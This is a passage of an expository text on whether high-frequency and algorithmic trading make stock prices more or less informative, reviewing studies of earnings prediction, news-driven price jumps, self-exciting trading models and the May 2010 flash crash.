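HFT can also make research more profitable. When market makers quote narrower spreads, a fund pays less to trade on its findings. If the spread narrows by one cent, a fund that buys 500,000 shares at the offer and later sells them at the bid saves €5,000.

Ibikunle and colleagues therefore measured HFT that supplies liquidity with limit orders separately from HFT that takes it with market orders. Public data do not identify either kind, so the researchers trained a model made up of many decision trees on the 2009 part of the Nasdaq records that Brogaard and colleagues used. The model learned to predict both kinds from 24 public measures, such as trading volume and spreads. They then used it to estimate HFT in 8,314 American stocks from January 2010 to October 2023.

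Liquidity-taking and liquidity-supplying HFT had opposite associations with the price jump ratio, which averaged 0.517. An increase in liquidity-taking HFT from the 25th to the 75th percentile (22 to 41 percent of volume) was associated with a 6.6 percent higher ratio. The same percentile increase in liquidity-supplying HFT (13 to 26 percent of volume) was associated with a 3.3 percent lower ratio. A second measure, of how strongly a quarter's share return reflects later earnings, showed the same pattern.

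This may explain Weller's result. Ibikunle and colleagues found that his measures of algorithmic trading rise with high-frequency trading that takes liquidity and fall with high-frequency trading that supplies it, so he probably measured mainly the liquidity-taking kind, which discourages research.

The estimates assume that HFT still leaves the same traces in public data as it did in 2009. The model detected a fall in both kinds of HFT when one American exchange deliberately slowed trading in 2017, which is some reassurance. But the 2009 records alone contain fewer than 500 earnings announcements and show no significant relationship, so the finding depends on the model's estimates. Ibikunle and colleagues do not claim that HFT caused the differences.

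Market making and back-running are different kinds of trading, but the same firm can do both. The HFT firms in the Swedish data did both within a single large order, first selling to the institution and later buying alongside it. A rule that favoured market makers could therefore also benefit some back-runners.

### Faster reactions to less research

Suppose a company's next earnings report will show that its shares are worth €4 more than people think. In a market with many analysts and slow traders, the price might rise by €2.40 in the month before the report and take an hour after it to gain the other €1.60. With fewer analysts and faster programs, the price might rise by only €1.60 beforehand and gain the other €2.40 within a second of publication. The second market reacts to public news far faster, but its price is less accurate during the month before the report.

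The measured differences are much smaller than that. Ibikunle and colleagues associate liquidity-taking HFT with a higher price jump ratio. For a €4 rise, this would mean that only about 14 cents of the rise shifts from before the announcement to the days around it. Even so, anyone who sells in the month before the report gets a little less, and a manager who consults the share price in that month learns a little less from it.

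An information share can't measure this loss, because it divides up only the price changes that happened. If a fund cancels a study, the information the study would have produced is missing from every trader's orders. HFT firms' share might even rise, because a larger fraction of the price movement would then come from their reactions to public announcements.

Some of the lost research may have been worth less to society than it would have cost. The theoretical paper *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) argues that as private information becomes cheaper, traders spend too much on it and then trade on it too heavily. If several funds pay for the same study, each hoping to trade a day before the others, the public gains little from the extra copies. But back-running reduces the return on any research that a fund has to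 trade on gradually, including a study of a small company that nobody else has examined.

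## Do stock prices still predict what companies will earn?

The price jump ratio measures how much of a company's news gets into its share price a few weeks early. But someone deciding whether to finance a new factory needs to know what the business will earn several years from now. If fast trading had discouraged a lot of research, share prices should have become worse at predicting profits that far ahead. American share prices and company accounts go back far enough to check this.

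### Turning prices into forecasts

Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, measured price informativeness by comparing companies with one another. For each year, they fitted the regression

Eₜ₊ₕ / Aₜ = a + b × log(Mₜ / Aₜ) + c × (Eₜ / Aₜ) + sector + error

where E is a company's yearly earnings before interest and taxes, A its total assets, M the market value of its shares and h the number of years ahead. The terms for current earnings and sector remove what anyone could have predicted from the latest accounts and the industry. The researchers took market values from the end of March, when investors have normally seen the previous year's accounts. Their measure is then

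price informativeness = b × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of log(M / A) across companies in that year.

Suppose b is 0.04 at a horizon of three years and σ is 0.80. Two companies in the same industry each have assets of $1 billion and the same current earnings, but their valuations are one standard deviation apart on a logarithmic scale. If one has a market value of $1 billion, the other is worth about $2.2 billion. The regression predicts that the more expensive company will earn $32 million more in the third year (0.04 × 0.80 × $1 billion), so informativeness is 3.2 cents per dollar of assets.

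Twenty years later, b is 0.05 and σ is 0.90, so informativeness has risen 41 percent, to 4.5 cents. If b had stayed at 0.04, the wider spread of valuations would still have raised it to 3.6 cents. But noise alone can't raise the measure this way, because valuations that differ for no good reason predict earnings less well, which reduces b.

### Better forecasts for the S&P 500, worse for the wider market

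Bai and colleagues applied this to S&P 500 companies outside finance from 1960 to 2014. Informativeness was about 60 percent higher in 2010 than in 1960 at a horizon of three years, and about 80 percent higher at five years. It rose only slightly at one year, where current earnings are already a good guide. They got a different result for all listed companies outside finance. The table gives averages in cents of yearly earnings per dollar of assets.

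| Period | S&P 500, 3 years ahead | S&P 500, 5 years ahead | All companies, 3 years ahead | All companies, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 1970s | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1980s | 4.2 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 1990s | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 2000s | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2010–14 | 4.0 | – | 1.5 | – |

The 60 and 80 percent figures come from a straight line fitted through all the years, but the decade averages change less evenly. Almost nine-tenths of the rise in the five-year figure between the 1960s and the 2000s had happened by the 1980s. The three-year figure for 2010–14 was slightly below the 1980s average. Bai and colleagues think a dip around 2000 explains the slowdown, because many companies with very high valuations then went on to earn little.

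The finding also depends on method. In their first draft, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013) reported that prices had not become more informative since 1960. They had not adjusted for inflation, which exaggerates the differences between companies' later earnings. At 10 percent inflation, a real gap of 3 cents looks like 4 cents after three years, so prices in the 1970s seemed more informative than they were. They also had not corrected for companies that leave the stock exchange, usually because another company buys them, or tested how well prices predict earnings five years ahead.

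These changes are reasonable, but the results still depend on how profit is measured. The increases shrink to 25 and 50 percent and are no longer statistically significant when net income replaces earnings before interest and taxes. They grow to 75 and 150 percent when cash flow from operations is used instead.

For the wider market, Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the mix of companies. From the late 1970s, many small, young companies with hard-to-predict profits joined the stock market, mostly on Nasdaq. Between 1960 and 2000, the spread of earnings relative to assets roughly quadrupled across all companies but hardly changed within the S&P 500. The decline means that an investor who picked a listed company at random could learn less from its price in 2005 than in 1965, but it doesn't prove that prices became less informative for any particular kind of company.

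### More data about large growth companies

The mix of companies in the S&P 500 may have changed too. In an early draft, Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2017), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, attributed most of the index's rise in informativeness to the fact that its members had become older and larger. For the published version, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, built a model that divides informativeness into three parts:

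informativeness = volatility × growth × data

Volatility is the variance of unexpected changes in earnings divided by the standard deviation of prices. Growth is the effect that a change in today's earnings should have on the value of the share, which is larger if such changes last. Data is the fraction of uncertainty about a company's earnings that investors' information removes:

data = 1 − (variance after investors use their information / variance before)

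After removing movements common to the whole market, the researchers estimated informativeness, volatility and growth for American companies outside finance from 1962 to 2016, looking three years ahead, and then solved for data. They classified the 500 companies with the highest market value as large, and those with a high market value relative to their book value as high-growth.

| Companies | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
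|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high growth | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Large, low growth | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Small, high growth | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Small, low growth | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

For large high-growth companies, the correction for growth makes a big difference. In the 1960s, an unexpected extra dollar of earnings was typically followed by an extra 99 cents a year later. By the 2010s, that had dropped to 91 cents, which reduced the growth part from 25.9 to 6.7. That drop alone would have cut informativeness by about three-quarters, but informativeness rose by about half. In the model, the difference is due mainly to investors knowing more.

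The individual figures are rough. Farboodi and colleagues imposed the 0.95 as a ceiling after their formula gave a value above one, which is impossible in the model. The estimate for small high-growth companies falls from 0.84 to 0.08 within a decade, and it is hard to believe that investors lost so much knowledge so quickly. The long rise for large high-growth companies is more credible, partly because the number of analysts covering high-growth companies also rose sharply in the 2000s and 2010s.

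Farboodi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much information is worth to investors. A fund that learns that a share is 20 percent underpriced can invest far more in a large company than in a small one before its own purchases push up the price. Large companies grew much larger in the 1990s and 2000s, so research on them became more profitable. Share prices of companies outside the S&P 500 were about as informative as those of members with similar characteristics, which suggests that size matters rather than index membership.

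### One company at a time

Comparing companies within a year treats them as if earnings and noise behaved alike in all of them. Dávila and Parlatore (2019), in *Identifying Price Informativeness*, avoided this by following each company separately. They also reversed the regression, so that earnings explain the price:

pₜ = β₀ + β₁θₜ + β₂θₜ₊₁ + εₜ

Here p is the price, θₜ is the company's current earnings, and θₜ₊₁ is its earnings in the next period, which investors don't yet know. If investors have learned something about the next period, the price will be higher before good results, and β₂ will be positive. The term ε covers everything else that moves the price.

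Suppose our manufacturer's share price tends to be €1 higher when the next quarter's earnings will be €0.10 per share better than expected. Other influences move the price by a standard deviation of €3. A price €3 above normal then seems to promise €0.30 of extra earnings, but that estimate has an error with a standard deviation of €0.30 as well. If unexpected changes in earnings have a standard deviation of €0.10, the best forecast gives the price a weight of

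(1 / 0.30²) / (1 / 0.30² + 1 / 0.10²) = 0.10

and so expects only €0.03 of extra earnings.

For American stocks between 1963 and 2017, Dávila and Parlatore found an average weight of 0.05 and a median of 0.02. At the median, the error in the price's signal is seven times as large as a typical earnings surprise. They concluded that prices contain far more noise than information. That is too broad if "information" means information about a share's fundamental value, which depends on many years of earnings. News about a product due in three years would count as noise in a forecast of next quarter's earnings.

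The weight rose for 58 percent of stocks between the first and second halves of the sample. The 2025 published version of *Identifying Price Informativeness* reports that prices have become steadily more informative for the average and median stock since the mid-1980s, and that the differences between stocks have widened. Prices were more informative for large, heavily traded stocks with many institutional owners and analysts, much as in the other two studies.

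The typical stock's price therefore became more informative by Dávila and Parlatore's measure, while prices across the market as a whole became less informative by Bai and colleagues' measure. One reason for the difference is that Bai and colleagues' measure combines how good a signal the price is with how much earnings vary, while Dávila and Parlatore's separates the two.

Farboodi and colleagues also calculated the precision of the price signal for their four groups. When they removed market-wide movements, precision fell in all four between the 1960s and the 2010s, for example from 80 to 16 for large high-growth companies. It rose when they left those movements in. Prices may have become better at reflecting news about the whole economy and worse at distinguishing one company's prospects from another's. The model implies that investors learned more about large high-growth companies even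 as prices became a less exact guide to what they knew.

### What the trends can say about machines

Most of the increase in the S&P 500 series came before 1990, when exchanges were far too slow for HFT. Computers could have helped in other ways, such as by making it easier for analysts to search company accounts. The jump in investors' data during the 2000s matches the spread of information technology in finance more closely, and Farboodi and colleagues link the two. But a fund would show up as having more data whether it bought better databases for its analysts or replaced those analysts with a program.

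Bai and colleagues also tested whether stock prices abruptly became better or worse at predicting earnings in 2000, 2001 or 2002. American exchanges began pricing stocks in one-cent steps in 2001, which made quick trades more profitable, and new rules on what companies must disclose came in 2000 and 2002. The researchers found no abrupt change in any of the three years. This is evidence against a sudden effect from any one reform, but such a test could easily miss an effect that built up over ten years.

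Disclosure could still explain part of the rise. If companies publish more of what their managers already know, prices predict earnings better without investors discovering anything new. Bai and colleagues reasoned that managers' own knowledge would then stay the same. They measured that knowledge by how well companies' investment spending, including research and development, predicted later earnings. Its power to predict earnings five years ahead rose by about 50 percent, although the estimates are noisy and only marginally significant. But managers might also have learned more from inside their companies and then published it.

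To rule this out, the researchers compared different kinds of company. Managers should have a bigger advantage over outsiders in judging existing factories than in judging future markets. Price informativeness rose much more for high-growth companies, whose value depends on future markets, which suggests that outside investors contributed. It was also higher, and rose more, where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. At the median listed company, institutional ownership grew from 12 percent in 1980 to 69 percent in 2014. However, these institutions include systematic funds, and the price doesn't show whether an analyst or a program made the better forecast.

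HFT started at different times on exchanges in several countries, which allows a more direct comparison. If prices become less informative on an exchange after HFT begins there, but not on exchanges still without it, a worldwide trend can't be the cause. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2019) made this comparison in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*. They found that prices predicted companies' later cash flows and investment less reliably when HFT was present, especially at longer horizons.

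Trades that last seconds are unlikely to disturb a five-year forecast directly. The result makes more sense if HFT discouraged slow research, as Weller's results for the month before earnings announcements also suggest. But HFT firms choose which exchanges to enter, and they may prefer those that are changing in other ways, such as installing faster computers or attracting new kinds of investor. The study is also a working paper. Its result is consistent with the American trends, because prices of large companies could have become more informative since the 1960s and still be less informative than they would have been without HFT.

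### When investors' software reads the same reports

The S&P 500 series ends in 2014, Farboodi and colleagues' data end in 2016, and the data in Dávila and Parlatore's 2019 draft end in 2017, all before investors had access to today's large language models. More recent work still relies on these studies for the long-run trend. *The Value of Information* (2026), for example, cites them and finds that private information about shares is worth surprisingly little to investors compared with the fees of actively managed funds. One interpretation it offers is that share prices are already highly efficient.

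*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) examines what could happen when investors use more capable software. One investor might visit a supplier and learn that orders are strong, while another uses AI to find a pattern in public reports. Both may trade profitably and move the price, but only the first has added a fact that was not already public.

In Shimao's model, better analysis of public reports can make investors trade less on private clues. At a given price, the number of extra shares an investor buys in response to a slightly better clue is

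β / (γv)

where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, γ the investor's dislike of risk and v the uncertainty that remains. Better software reduces β, because it has already predicted part of what the clue would reveal. It also reduces v, which encourages larger trades, so the net effect is not obvious.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, a share pays θ + ε, and nobody can learn ε. If the clue's error and ε each have a variance of one, γ is one, and public reports leave θ with a variance of one, then β is 0.5, v is 1.5 and the response is 0.33. If better software halves the variance of θ, β falls to 0.33, v falls to 1.33 and the response falls to 0.25. The investor forecasts better but trades a quarter less on the clue, so the price reveals less of the clue.

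In one of Shimao's numerical examples, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell by about 16 percent after advanced AI entered the market and investors retrained their programs. A separate simulation with neural networks measured how much seeing the price improved an observer's forecasts. As more traders adopted the stronger AI, that improvement grew by 12.4 percent for an observer with limited software and shrank by 6.8 percent for one with advanced software.

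Historical data show a similar difference between simple and more powerful models. Shimao trained one statistical model of each kind to predict American companies' quarterly earnings relative to analysts' earlier forecasts, then added the latest share price, market value and monthly return to both. Across 58,807 observations, each covering one company in one quarter, the added data reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60 percent and the powerful model's by 0.14 percent. These gains are tiny, as we would expect for a forecast only a quarter ahead. The test also can't show that AI trading changed the prices, since both models used the same ones.

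A price can help one person predict earnings while adding almost nothing to what another already knows. Bai and colleagues' regression controls only for current earnings and industry when it measures how well prices predict future earnings. If trading programs got better at reading old annual reports, the regression could show prices becoming more informative even in years when fewer investors visited suppliers.

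## How much of what prices do can people explain?

Share prices of large American companies predict earnings better than they did in the 1960s. But a price that predicts earnings well over five years can still drop 3 percent in an afternoon for no reason that anyone can find. To judge whether people can explain prices, researchers have to look for the causes of individual price changes.

### Large moves and the next day's newspaper

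*What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) was an early and influential attempt to measure how much of the movement in stock prices news can explain, made before software placed many orders. The paper first examined monthly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1926 to 1985. It used past data to predict seven series, including dividends, industrial production and inflation, and treated the prediction errors as news. This news explained about a fifth of the variance of returns. Investors may notice a slump before it appears in the statistics, so the paper also tried adding the figures for the next two months, but this still explained only about a third of the variance.

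Economic statistics leave out wars and elections. Cutler and co-authors therefore collected 49 political and world events that had been the lead story in the *New York Times* and that its business pages described as important to investors. Some had large effects. Share prices fell 6.6 percent on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, and 4.4 percent on the Monday after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But most responses were fairly small, and many of the largest market moves came on days without major news.

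In the working paper *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues started instead from the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which American share prices rose or fell by at least 2.5 percent. Trained readers sorted the explanations in the next day's newspapers into 17 categories, including "unknown". Journalists had no explanation for 17 percent of the moves. Over about ninety years, that fraction fell from roughly 35 to 10 percent in both the United States and Britain. It was highest when people did all the trading, so machines can't be the main reason why some large daily moves are unexplained.

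Some of the explanations are doubtful. On 26 December 2018, American shares rose by about 5 percent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors could not explain it, the *New York Times* credited strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, including a planned government trip to China. But Baker and colleagues have evidence that many of the explanations have some basis in fact. Moves that journalists attributed to monetary policy were much more common on or just after days when the US central bank's rate-setting committee met. When the newspapers gave a clear and consistent reason, more of the day's price movement tended to occur within a single 15-minute period, as we would expect if one announcement had caused it.

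Cornell (2013), in *What Moves Stock Prices*, repeated the exercise of Cutler and co-authors. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, he thought the mystery had deepened because the unexplained moves had become larger. He found it hard to see how one day's news could justify revaluing all American shares by 5 to 10 percent.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different standards. Baker and colleagues ask whether observers could name a trigger, and leave open whether the move was the right size for it. Suppose the central bank unexpectedly cuts interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and shares rise by 5 percent. A journalist can name the cause with confidence, but an economist who calculates that lower rates justify a rise of 1 percent still has to explain the other 4 points. Better journalism and economic statistics may also explain much of the growing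 clarity, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Cornell's standard is closer to what an interpretable price requires.

### Jumps that last a minute

Newspapers don't report most price changes. Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues compared one-minute price changes in about 160 American stocks with the Dow Jones news feed from November 2005 to June 2006 in *Stock price jumps* (2008). They counted a change as a jump if it was more than four times the average for the surrounding two hours. If our manufacturer's shares usually move by 2 cents a minute, a 9-cent move in one minute would count as a jump.

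By this definition, the typical stock had seven or eight jumps a day but only one news item every three days. Most news items didn't cause a jump, and the chance of a jump only doubled in the two minutes after publication. The researchers then also counted moves in the whole market or in an industry as news, assuming that something important must have happened. This explained at most about a fifth of the jumps.

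The volatility that followed the other jumps makes it less likely that the researchers simply missed the news behind them. If both kinds of jump had the same cause, prices should have calmed down equally fast. After a jump with news, the extra volatility shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the time that had passed, so after 25 minutes about 4 percent of the first minute's level remained. After a jump without news, it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that time, which left about 20 percent.

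Joulin and colleagues also ruled out unusually large trades as the main cause of price jumps. They suspect that order books run short of offers. At any moment, the waiting orders amount to between 0.001% and 0.01% of a company's market value. If traders cancel these orders at the first sign of trouble, an ordinary order can move the price a long way. This is a conjecture, since the study did not track the order book before each jump.

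Later results are similar. *Riding Wavelets* (2024) counted a jump as news-related if it came within three minutes of a company news item or a major American announcement, and only about 4.3 percent of jumps qualified. The paper notes that these labels miss some real causes. For example, a decision by oil exporters can move an airline's shares without any news item mentioning the airline.

### Why the answers differ so much

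Journalists could explain 83 percent of large daily moves, while news labels match about 4 percent of one-minute jumps. The size of the moves explains part of this gap. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud reports in *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) that news accounts for a greater share of larger jumps. In his figures, the number of jumps above a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power of 2.7 for jumps with news and 4 for jumps without. Each time the size doubles, the ratio of jumps with news to jumps without grows by a factor of about 2.5. But jumps with news would outnumber the others only at about 60 times the normal price change, far beyond anything in the data.

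Baker and colleagues found the same tendency in daily data. From 1945 to 2019, journalists had no explanation for 9.6 percent of moves above 2.5 percent and for 17.2 percent of moves between 2 and 2.5 percent. In a small random sample of ordinary days, they had none for 43 percent.

How much news explains also depends on the time of day, because companies tend to publish their biggest surprises when the exchange is closed. In *Information, trading, and volatility*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues used software to identify news about companies' fundamentals, and found that it accounted for 49.6 percent of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4 percent during trading hours. Joulin and colleagues looked only at trading hours, when news explains less.

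A three-minute limit is also strict. If a fund manager reads a report at 10:00 and starts buying at 10:20, any jump she causes counts as unexplained. A journalist who writes that evening can link the jump to the report, but can also link unrelated events.

### Splitting price changes into information and noise

None of these methods can detect information that never reaches the news, such as what the pension fund's analysts learned about the manufacturer. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *What moves stock prices?*, avoided headlines altogether. (Brogaard also worked on the Nasdaq study of HFT firms, but with a different team.) They used the same division into a lasting part and a temporary part as the research on price discovery, and applied it to daily returns:

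return = μ + θₘεₘ + θₓεₓ + θᵣεᵣ + Δs

Here μ is the share's normal daily return. The three ε terms are surprises in the whole market's return (εₘ), in net buying of the share (εₓ), and in the rest of the share's return (εᵣ). Each θ is the lasting effect of one unit of surprise, and Δs is the change in the temporary part. The researchers interpret the first lasting effect as market-wide information, the second as private information that traders reveal by trading, and the third as public information about the company. They count Δs as noise.

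In one illustration, a burst of buying raises a share's price by 0.90 percent on the first day. The next day the price falls by 0.16 percent, and it eventually settles 0.45 percent above its starting price. Half of the first day's rise is therefore information and half is noise. Slow reactions also create noise. If good news raises the price by 1 percent on the first day and by 2 percent in the end, the missing 1 percent counts as a negative error on the first day.

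The team repeated this for every common stock on the three main American exchanges in every year from 1960 to 2015. On average, public information about the company accounted for 37 percent of the variance, private information for 24 percent, market-wide information for 8 percent and noise for 31 percent.

Noise made up a much larger share of price variance over shorter periods. For 1989, Brogaard and colleagues calculated from older research that it made up about 82 percent of the variance from one trade to the next, compared with 31 percent of the variance of daily returns. The spread explains part of the difference. If one trade happens at the bid and the next at the offer, the price appears to rise by the full spread although nothing has changed. A one-day return can include the same jump, but it also includes a whole day's information.

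The noise share fell from 35 percent in 1960–1997 to 26 percent in 1998–2015, and a longer series puts it at around 20 percent in the years up to 2020. It peaked in 1997, after Nasdaq dealers had colluded to keep spreads wide, and then declined while price steps shrank and trading became easier. Fast market makers may have contributed to the decline by narrowing spreads, but the study did not test that separately. It found that company-specific information continued to gain importance while algorithmic trading grew.

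Small companies account for most of the decline in noise, but Bai and colleagues and Farboodi and colleagues found that the prices of large companies had improved most as predictors of earnings. Both findings can be right, because narrower spreads can remove short-lived errors from a small company's price without making it a better predictor of the company's profits three years later.

These results do not show that people can explain the other 69 percent of the variance. The researchers followed each surprise for 15 trading days, so they would count a price rise as information even if it left the share overpriced for a year. "Public information" is what remains after they removed market movements, trading and noise, and they did not match it to any news. Their measure of net buying is also crude, because it counts a whole day's trading volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if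 it fell. A different measure moved some of the variance from private to public information. The noise estimate is more useful, because it gives a rough minimum for the daily price movement that has no lasting connection with value.

### Price changes that set off other price changes

If news doesn't cause most small moves, earlier moves may. A program that sees the midpoint rise may revise its quotes, and its new quotes may lead another program to trade. Hawkes models describe such chains. They are self-exciting, which means that each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The expected number of events per second at time t is

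λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

where μ is now the rate of events that come from outside the chain, the sum covers all earlier events at times tᵢ, and h describes how strongly an event still affects the rate some time later. The simplest choice for h is exponential:

h(t) = nβe^(−βt)

With n = 0.7 and β = 0.5 per second, an event initially raises the rate by 0.35 events per second. This effect halves every 1.4 seconds and adds up to 0.7 extra events over time. That total is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

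The extra events trigger others in turn. One outside event therefore leads on average to

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

events, including itself. Earlier events triggered 2.3 of these 3.3, or 70 percent, so the branching ratio is also the fraction of all events that come from inside the chain. The total grows quickly as n approaches one. It is 10 events at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At exactly one, the critical value, the average has no upper limit.

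In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 that trade in Chicago. They used about 24 million changes in the midpoint between January 1998 and August 2010. They concluded that outside events accounted for 70 percent of price changes in 1998 but less than 30 percent from 2007 onwards, which means the branching ratio rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. They compared this ratio to a safety reading at a nuclear plant, because it measures how close the market is to activity that sustains itself without outside events.

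### The dispute over the branching ratio

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud challenged this in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). As the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains, they objected to the exponential form of h. In real markets, the influence of an event declines much more slowly, following a power law, so some of the events it triggers come long afterwards. When they allowed for this, they found that the branching ratio for the same futures contract had stayed close to one throughout the decade, with no upward trend.

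Filimonov and Sornette fitted their model to periods of 10 to 30 minutes. If an event triggers another two hours later, such a fit counts the second one as coming from outside. This could create a false trend in the estimates. Suppose each event triggers 0.9 others on average, and this never changes. If only a third of them come soon enough for the model to link them, the estimate will be about 0.3. If faster computers raise that fraction to almost four-fifths, the estimate will rise to about 0.7, although the market is no more self-exciting than before.

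Filimonov and Sornette knew that short periods miss slow effects. They chose them because the outside rate μ changes during the day, and they needed it to be roughly constant. Ignoring such changes can cause the opposite error. Hardiman and Bouchaud later confirmed the near-critical level with a simpler method that does not require a particular form of h. It compares the mean and variance of the number of events in long periods of equal length:

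n = 1 − √(mean / variance)

When events are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the mean equals the variance and n is zero. But suppose that no event triggers another, and that half the periods are quiet, averaging 100 events, and half are busy, averaging 300. The mean is 200, the variance is 10,200, and the formula gives an n of 0.86. Researchers can correct for regular patterns, such as the rush at the opening and close of trading. A sudden surge of outside news is much harder to separate from a chain reaction.

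So the rising trend may come from ignoring slow effects, and the near-critical level may come partly from busy and quiet spells. We can be fairly confident that one price change often leads to others, but we can't be confident about how often this happens or whether it has become more common.

The data also limited what Filimonov and Sornette could learn about machines. Their records gave times only to the nearest second, so they assigned each event a random time within its second. Simulations suggested that this distorted the estimate little, but the simulated markets had settings close to those Filimonov and Sornette had already estimated. If many reactions take only milliseconds, as in high-frequency trading, the random times erase their order.

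### Triggered inside the market, but about value

Even an accurate branching ratio of 0.7 would not mean that 70 percent of price movement had nothing to do with value. The model that Filimonov and Sornette used treats every change in the midpoint alike, whatever its size or direction. If the midpoint moves up one step and back ten times, that adds 20 events but leaves the price where it was. A high branching ratio can therefore come from many tiny changes that cancel out. The "outside" events are those whose timing earlier events don't help to predict, so they could include a trader's whim as well as news.

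The pension fund's purchase shows the problem more clearly. If each of its roughly 2,500 small trades moved the midpoint and the model linked all the later changes to the first, it would classify 2,499 of the 2,500 changes, or 99.96 percent, as triggered inside the market. But the analysts' judgment, formed outside the market, caused all of the trades.

Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge that their model captures order splitting as well as herding, in which traders imitate one another. Joulin and colleagues link splitting to the observed long runs of similar orders. It is less clear that splitting explains the rise in the estimated branching ratio. In the E-mini data, the average trade grew from about 2 contracts in 1998 to 12 in 2009, whereas we would expect it to shrink if traders had simply cut the same orders into smaller pieces. But the orders may have grown even faster than the trades,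 as large institutions moved into a market that had first attracted small investors.

Programs' reactions to each other can also carry information. In Taibi and colleagues' Euro Stoxx data, the orders with the highest signal-to-noise ratio were responses to a trade that had happened only microseconds earlier.

Filimonov and Sornette's estimate of triggered price changes more than doubled between 1998 and 2010. If triggered changes were unrelated to value, noise should have increased too, but Brogaard and colleagues estimated a lower noise share for individual stocks after 1997 than before. The comparison is loose because the first estimate covers an index future over minutes, while the second covers thousands of stocks over days. The second estimate also doesn't count errors that last longer than 15 trading days as noise.

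Some chains of triggered trades push prices away from value. In a crowded trade, where many funds hold similar positions, one fund's sales can lower the price enough to force the next fund to sell, even when there is no news about the companies. A Hawkes model could give the same branching ratio for those forced sales as for the pension fund's purchases. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know who sent the orders and why, and whether the price later recovered.

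## What happens when algorithms react to one another within seconds?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next few. Traders use the term "flash crash" for a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes. Regulators could see which account made every trade in the main futures market, so they could trace who reacted to whom. The data used to estimate the branching ratio don't show this.

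### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Share prices had already fallen that day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, the contracts on the S&P 500 that Filimonov and Sornette studied. The company was selling these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a further fall. The program was designed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It had no limit on price or time, unlike the pension fund trader's order, which had a maximum price of €40.60. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and CFTC, which supervise American shares and futures, gives these details, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

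HFT firms, other market makers, long-term investors and arbitrage traders bought the first contracts. The arbitrage traders bought futures and sold shares or index funds, which spread the selling to the stock market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the futures and a large S&P 500 fund both fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44.

HFT firms then began to trade rapidly with one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The sell program's rule required it to sell another 90 contracts for every 1,000 they passed among themselves, although no new buyer had arrived. The agencies' report concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading a given amount quickly without moving the price much.

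By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said that several traders had just lowered the price by 12.75 points, about 1 percent, in half a second by selling 1,100 contracts.

The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds. It does this automatically when stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders once the price falls to a preset level, could set one another off. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the first price afterwards. The price stabilised, soon began to rise, and by 3:08 was almost back to its level before the drop. CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with helping the recovery. The timing is consistent with that claim, though CME has an interest in making it.

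When the pause began, the sell program had about 40,000 contracts left. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the seller continued until 2:51, by which time the price was rising. The program's selling therefore can't explain the crash by itself; buyers also had to disappear.

### Why fast buyers did not hold on

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of all trades in the contract from 3 to 6 May, from more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding small positions relative to their trading volume, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They based these groups only on the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

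The HFT accounts had made up 34 percent of volume on the earlier days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. HFT firms can reach a third of a market's volume by buying and reselling a small stock of contracts many times over, so their share of volume doesn't show how large a sale they can absorb.

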